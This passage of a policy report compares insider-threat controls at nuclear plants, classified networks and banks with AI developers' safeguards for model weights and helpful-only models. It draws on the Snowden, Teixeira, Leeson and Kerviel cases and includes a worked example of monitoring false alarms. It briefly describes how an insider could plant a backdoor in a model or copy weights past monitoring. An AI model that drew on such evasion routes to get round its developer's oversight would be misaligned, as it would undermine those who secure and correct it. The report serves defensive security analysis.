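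In 2009, a US government advisory board on biosecurity advised against requiring every laboratory with select agents to have a formal reliability program like those for nuclear weapons, partly because it found little evidence that such programs can predict who will become a threat. It also feared that they would drive researchers out of the field. *Seven Science-Based Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats*, a review of 35 years of research, however, finds that people have become better at understanding and reducing some types of insider threat, though significant gaps remain.

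A binding rule does not guarantee a working safeguard. In 2006, the inspector general of the US health department reported that most of the 15 universities audited did not fully follow the select agent rules. Problems included weak access control and poor inventories. The universities were still getting used to new requirements, so the figure may be out of date. AI developers' voluntary promises get much less outside inspection.

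The NRC has also reconsidered which of its checks are worth the money. In June 2026, it proposed to stop requiring repeat credit checks. It considers a credit check useful when someone first gets access, but thinks criminal record updates and colleagues' observations are better at detecting later problems. Supervisors would no longer have to write annual reviews of employees they see often. The interval between audits would grow from 12 to 24 months for contractors' programs, and from 24 to 36 months for the plants' own programs.

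The NRC expects the full proposal, which covers much more than vetting, to save the industry between $557 million and $1 billion over 30 years. It would also let some plants drop psychological assessments altogether if they can show that an attacker could not cause a serious release of radiation, even if no guards or operators intervened. AI developers' capability thresholds similarly match safeguards to the possible harm. The proposal came from an executive order to reduce regulatory burdens, so it is only modest evidence that the checks add little. In July, the NRC extended the public comment period.

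The cheapest measure these cases suggest for an AI developer is probably to use the information it already has, which the army failed to do with Ivins and Google failed to do with Ding. Giving every engineer a personality test would cost more and produce mostly false alarms. Having staff work in pairs on the few most dangerous tasks would also help against insiders whom no test could identify.

### Counterparts in AI developers' frameworks

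| Control | Where it applies | Nearest counterpart in AI developers' published frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator's description of the attacker, including inside help | US nuclear plants | Anthropic's ASL-3 list of attackers, which the company writes itself and which leaves out insiders with access to weights |
| Background investigation before access | US nuclear plants; FBI check for all select agents | OpenAI screens employees and contractors but does not publish what it checks |
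| Psychological or suitability assessment | US nuclear plants; laboratories with Tier 1 agents | None published |
| Government decision on each person's access | Belgian nuclear plants; US select agents | None |
| Duty to report colleagues' worrying behavior | US nuclear plants; reporting procedures for Tier 1 agents | Anthropic's 2024 plan to teach staff about insider risk and encourage reports |
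| Drug and alcohol tests | US nuclear plants | None published |
| Two people present throughout a task | Nuclear weapons; certain areas of Belgian plants; US plants after a credible threat | Multi-party approval of access to weights at Anthropic and OpenAI, without a described duty to watch the work |
| Shared list of people denied access | US nuclear plants | None published |
| Records of dangerous material | Nuclear sites; select agent laboratories | Logs of access to weights; no published register of who holds helpful-only models |
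| Regular inspection by a regulator | US nuclear plants; select agent laboratories | Outside reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports, required only in some cases |

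## Classified networks and banks

Intelligence agencies and banks resemble AI developers more closely than nuclear plants do. Most of what their insiders steal or alter is digital, and thousands of people need access to it for ordinary work. The US government protects classified information largely by vetting and monitoring people, while banks rely more on dividing tasks so that nobody can complete a risky transaction alone. Both have had insiders who got around these controls for months or years.

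### Clearances and continuous vetting

A US security clearance is the government's decision that someone may see information up to a certain level, such as Secret or Top Secret. An agency or contractor first offers the person a job and sponsors the application. The government then investigates the applicant's background and decides on eligibility, according to a RAND guide to the process. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) is responsible for 85% of these decisions, according to its *Personnel Vetting (PV)* (2025).

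Until recently, the US government reinvestigated clearance holders every few years. It now uses continuous vetting, in which software regularly checks official records for new problems such as arrests. About four million clearance holders were enrolled by December 2024, according to Defense One (2025). ExecutiveGov reports that the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency has since stopped requesting the periodic reinvestigations. Continuous vetting detects arrests much sooner, but it misses anything that doesn't appear in a record.

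To read a classified document, a person is supposed to have both a clearance and a "need to know", meaning a work-related reason to see that particular information. The most sensitive material is divided into compartments, each of which requires separate approval.

### Executive Order 13587

In 2010, Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst, gave hundreds of thousands of documents to WikiLeaks. President Obama responded in October 2011 with Executive Order 13587, which requires every agency with access to classified networks to run an insider threat program. Minimum standards for these programs followed in November 2012. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents* (2011) contains both texts, which are still the basis of the center's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024).

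Agencies must be able to monitor what users do on all their classified networks. Cleared staff sign an agreement acknowledging the monitoring, and within 30 days of starting they learn how foreign recruiters work and how to report a suspicious colleague. A central team can combine computer logs with personnel files, travel records, financial disclosures and polygraph results. Such a team might have connected Google's records of Linwei Ding's uploads and badge use before he appeared in Beijing.

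The standards define a cleared employee as someone "other than the President and Vice President", whereas Anthropic's recommendation to the industry includes the chief executive. The order also forbids agencies from using these programs against lawful whistleblowing.

Many agencies had still not fully met the 2012 standards when the government's insider threat task force developed further guidance in 2018.

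### Edward Snowden at the NSA

Edward Snowden worked for contractors of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. The House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures of Former National Security Agency Contractor* (2016) is the most detailed official account of how he took the agency's documents. Barton Gellman, a journalist who had reported on the documents, called the review's summary one-sided and "contemptuous of fact" in a commentary for The Century Foundation. His criticism is a good reason to be cautious about the committee's judgements of Snowden's character, but the technical account is probably more reliable because much of it rests on the NSA's own reconstruction.

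The first failure was in vetting Snowden, who had clashed repeatedly with his supervisors at the CIA, his previous employer. The NSA found nothing against him when it checked the shared clearance database in March 2009, and it missed an entry that appeared soon afterwards. The CIA refused him access to its information in 2010 because of that entry, but he later returned to work at the NSA. The investigators who vetted him again in 2011 did not contact his CIA supervisors and obtained character references only from his mother and his girlfriend.

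In 2012, Snowden became a systems administrator at an NSA site in Hawaii. On 12 July, three weeks after a manager reprimanded him for an angry email, he began downloading documents in bulk with two ordinary download tools that administrators were allowed to have. The copying did not set off the NSA's alerts for abnormal traffic because part of his job was to move large numbers of files between servers.

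Snowden also used his administrator privileges to search colleagues' personal drives, and persuaded several colleagues to give him their credentials. When another administrator asked why he was using so much storage, Snowden gave an explanation that fitted his job.

To get the files out, he used a type of desktop computer that the NSA was phasing out in favor of terminals without their own storage. He needed no special approval to use it. When he moved to an analyst's job in 2013, his new desk didn't have one, so he drove back to his old building after hours. In May he told his supervisor that he needed medical leave, then flew to Hong Kong. His employer started looking for him on 3 June, two days before the first article appeared.

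The committee estimates that Snowden took about 1.5 million documents. It thinks three fairly simple measures would have stopped him or greatly reduced that number: automatically detecting the misuse of download tools, disabling ports for removable storage, and requiring a second person to approve transfers to such storage. Snowden says he wanted to expose unlawful surveillance, and in 2020 a federal appeals court ruled that the NSA's bulk collection of phone records had been illegal. But a thief with worse motives could have used the same methods.

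### What the NSA fixed

The NSA drew up 40 security improvements after the leak, and Congress ordered a two-person rule for the agency's most privileged administrators. In June 2015, the NSA reported that it had completed 34 of the 40 improvements.

The Department of Defense Inspector General then examined seven of the improvements, chosen because they concerned the riskiest kinds of access. In August 2016, it reported that two were working, two were partly in place and three were not effective. The NSA had not fully introduced technology to monitor privileged users. It had also failed to reduce the number of these users or the number of people allowed to move data on removable storage.

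The NSA did not know how many privileged users it had before the leak, because it had kept the count in a spreadsheet it no longer had. It withdrew privileges from some of them, made them reapply, and reported the result as a reduction in privileged users. The number then rose steadily. Auditors also found unlocked server racks at three of the four sites they visited. The NSA replied that it had acted quickly in an emergency and that no set of measures could eliminate the risk.

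The audit shows how far a self-report can differ from an inspector's findings, even at an agency with strong reasons to guard against insider threats. The security controls that Anthropic listed in August 2026 have not had a comparable public audit.

### Jack Teixeira and the unreported warnings

Jack Teixeira was a junior computer specialist in the Massachusetts Air National Guard. His job maintaining a Top Secret network also let him read the intelligence on it. From about February 2022 he posted classified information in a Discord chat group, first as typed text and later as photographs of documents he had taken home. FBI agents arrested him in April 2023, and a judge later sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

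Colleagues had noticed him several times, according to the Department of the Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023):

- In July or August 2022, someone saw him reading intelligence and told his supervisor, who did not record it.
- On 15 September, a colleague saw him copying information onto a note. He was told to shred it, but nobody checked that he did.
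- On 25 October, he asked unusually detailed questions at a briefing, and his superiors ordered him to stop his research.
- On 30 January 2023, a colleague caught him reading intelligence again. Security officials received only a much milder version of events.

Three people deliberately withheld the full details from security officials, though they knew they had a duty to report him. Some in the unit feared that the officials might "overreact". The inspector general concluded that the leaks might have ended months earlier if any of the three had come forward.

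Other controls were weak too. Many staff assumed that anyone with a clearance and a login could read anything on the network. The unit encouraged its technicians to attend weekly intelligence briefings to help them understand why their work mattered. At night, Teixeira was sometimes alone for hours, and nothing limited what he could print. His background check had turned up some negative information, but the investigators did not share it with his unit.

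The Air Force disciplined 15 people, from staff sergeant to colonel, according to Defense One (2023). The Pentagon set up an office to oversee user monitoring and ordered plans for detecting electronic devices in secure rooms, though device detectors would not have stopped Teixeira from carrying paper home.

AI developers have similar technicians, who keep the servers running but have no reason to query a helpful-only model. A company can often use software to prevent them from doing so, for example by encrypting the model so that an administrator can restart a machine but cannot use the model running on it.

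### Rogue traders

Banks assume that some employees will be tempted to commit fraud. Under separation of duties, the trader who makes a deal does not confirm it, record it or pay for it. Large payments need two approvals. A risk department that does not report to the traders checks their positions. US regulators advise banks to make staff in sensitive jobs take at least two consecutive weeks off each year, because a fraud that needs daily attention may be discovered while someone else does the job.

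The British bank Barings failed to separate duties at its Singapore futures business. Nick Leeson ran both the trading and the office that settled the trades, so he could hide his losses in an unused error account. In 1994, the bank's internal auditors warned about his double role, but management left him in it. Staff in London kept sending him money to cover what they thought were clients' positions. By the time Barings collapsed in February 1995, he had lost £827 million.

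The French bank Société Générale did separate these duties, but Jérôme Kerviel knew how the checks worked because he had worked in the department that processed trades. He made huge bets on share prices and entered fictitious trades that seemed to cancel them out. When a check was about to expose a fictitious trade, he could delete the trade and enter another. The bank discovered positions of about €50 billion in January 2008 and lost €4.9 billion closing them.

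The bank's inquiry found about 75 warnings over the preceding year and a half. Staff looked into many of them and accepted Kerviel's explanations, much as a colleague had accepted Snowden's. Kerviel also took only four days off in 2007. He maintained that his superiors knew what he was doing. In 2016 a French appeals court cut the damages he owed to €1 million because of the bank's own failings.

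An AI developer would repeat the mistake at Barings if the engineer who added training data also controlled the record of changes to it. Mandatory leave is less useful. It might reveal a private project that Vera, the hypothetical evaluator, has to keep explaining to colleagues. But no one has to maintain a backdoor once it is in the model, and a thief may need only one day.

### Why most alarms are false

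Insiders often go undetected for a long time. A 2012 Carnegie Mellon University study examined 80 fraud cases in the US financial sector, 67 of them involving insiders. On average, the insiders had worked for their employer for more than five years before starting the fraud, which then went undetected for 32 months. The study covers only detected frauds, so the true average time to detection may be longer.

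More sensitive monitoring would catch some insiders sooner, but most of the people it flagged would be innocent, as with reliability screening at nuclear sites. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI developer has 5,000 employees, two of whom are malicious. Each week its monitor has a 10% chance of flagging a malicious employee and a 0.1% chance of flagging an innocent one. An investigator then reviews the file of each flagged employee and clears 95% of the innocent ones but also 20% of the malicious ones.

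| Stage, over one year | Innocent | Malicious | Share who are malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| All employees | 4,998 | 2 | 0.04% |
| Flagged at least once | About 253 | About 2 | 0.8% |
| Still suspected after the review | About 13 | About 1.6 | 11% |

The monitor almost certainly flags both malicious employees within the year, since the chance of missing each one for all 52 weeks is 0.9^52, or about 0.4%. But more than 99% of the people it flags are innocent, and even after the review, about eight in nine suspects are innocent.

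The workload would be manageable. About five people a week would need a review, and Anthropic's researchers already examine about 50 cases a week from the systems that monitor its models. The greater danger is that investigators would come to expect innocent explanations because they nearly always find one.

Continuous vetting produces alerts on a much larger scale. *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, a post on a job board for cleared workers, gives a rate of about 1.13 new actionable alerts per hundred people each quarter, which would be about 45,000 alerts a quarter for four million people. Many may justify a conversation about debt or drinking, but very few can involve spies. The rate is therefore a poor measure of how many disloyal employees the system catches, and no public data show how many it misses.

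### Inspection, reporting and vetting at AI companies

AI developers face much less outside inspection than government agencies or banks. Inspectors general and the government's insider threat task force can examine agencies' insider programs, and regulators regularly examine banks. Outside reviewers of AI developers have mostly looked at Anthropic's written risk assessments, and Illinois's annual audits have not begun.

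Banks and agencies also have broader duties to report than AI developers do. A US bank must report suspected crimes by its own staff to the Treasury, usually within 30 days, however small the amount. Cleared employees must report suspicious colleagues, though the case of Teixeira's unit shows that this duty alone may not be enough. The EU's code requires AI developers to report stolen weights, but California's law requires this only if someone is hurt. Neither clearly requires a report when an employee misuses a helpful-only model without causing serious harm.

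The government has far more power to vet people than a company does. It can ask for polygraph tests and financial disclosures, and search records that private employers cannot see. US law helps banks somewhat by generally barring people convicted of crimes of dishonesty from working at an insured bank without a regulator's consent. An AI developer with a classified contract can sponsor clearances for the staff who work on it, but it cannot get a clearance for Vera just because she uses a dangerous model.

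Extending clearances to AI developers would slow hiring and narrow the pool of candidates. According to ClearanceJobs, Top Secret investigations take 120 to 240 days, and many candidates wait six months to a year or longer. A developer may release several models in that time. The official figures may also be unreliable, since GAO, Congress's audit office, found errors in the statistics used to oversee the process. Non-citizens are generally ineligible for clearances, which would exclude many leading AI researchers. ExecutiveGov reports that unresolved vetting alerts have also kept some cleared employees of contractors from moving to new jobs.

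Strict compartments also make it harder for colleagues to share ideas. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, US agencies came under pressure to share more intelligence because they had failed to combine what each of them knew. The wider sharing that followed made it easier for Manning and Snowden to reach so many documents. An AI developer faces the same trade-off when it decides how many safety researchers may study its most dangerous models. It could limit the harm to collaboration by reserving the strictest vetting and compartments for the few people who can copy weights, change training data without review or use a helpful-only model.
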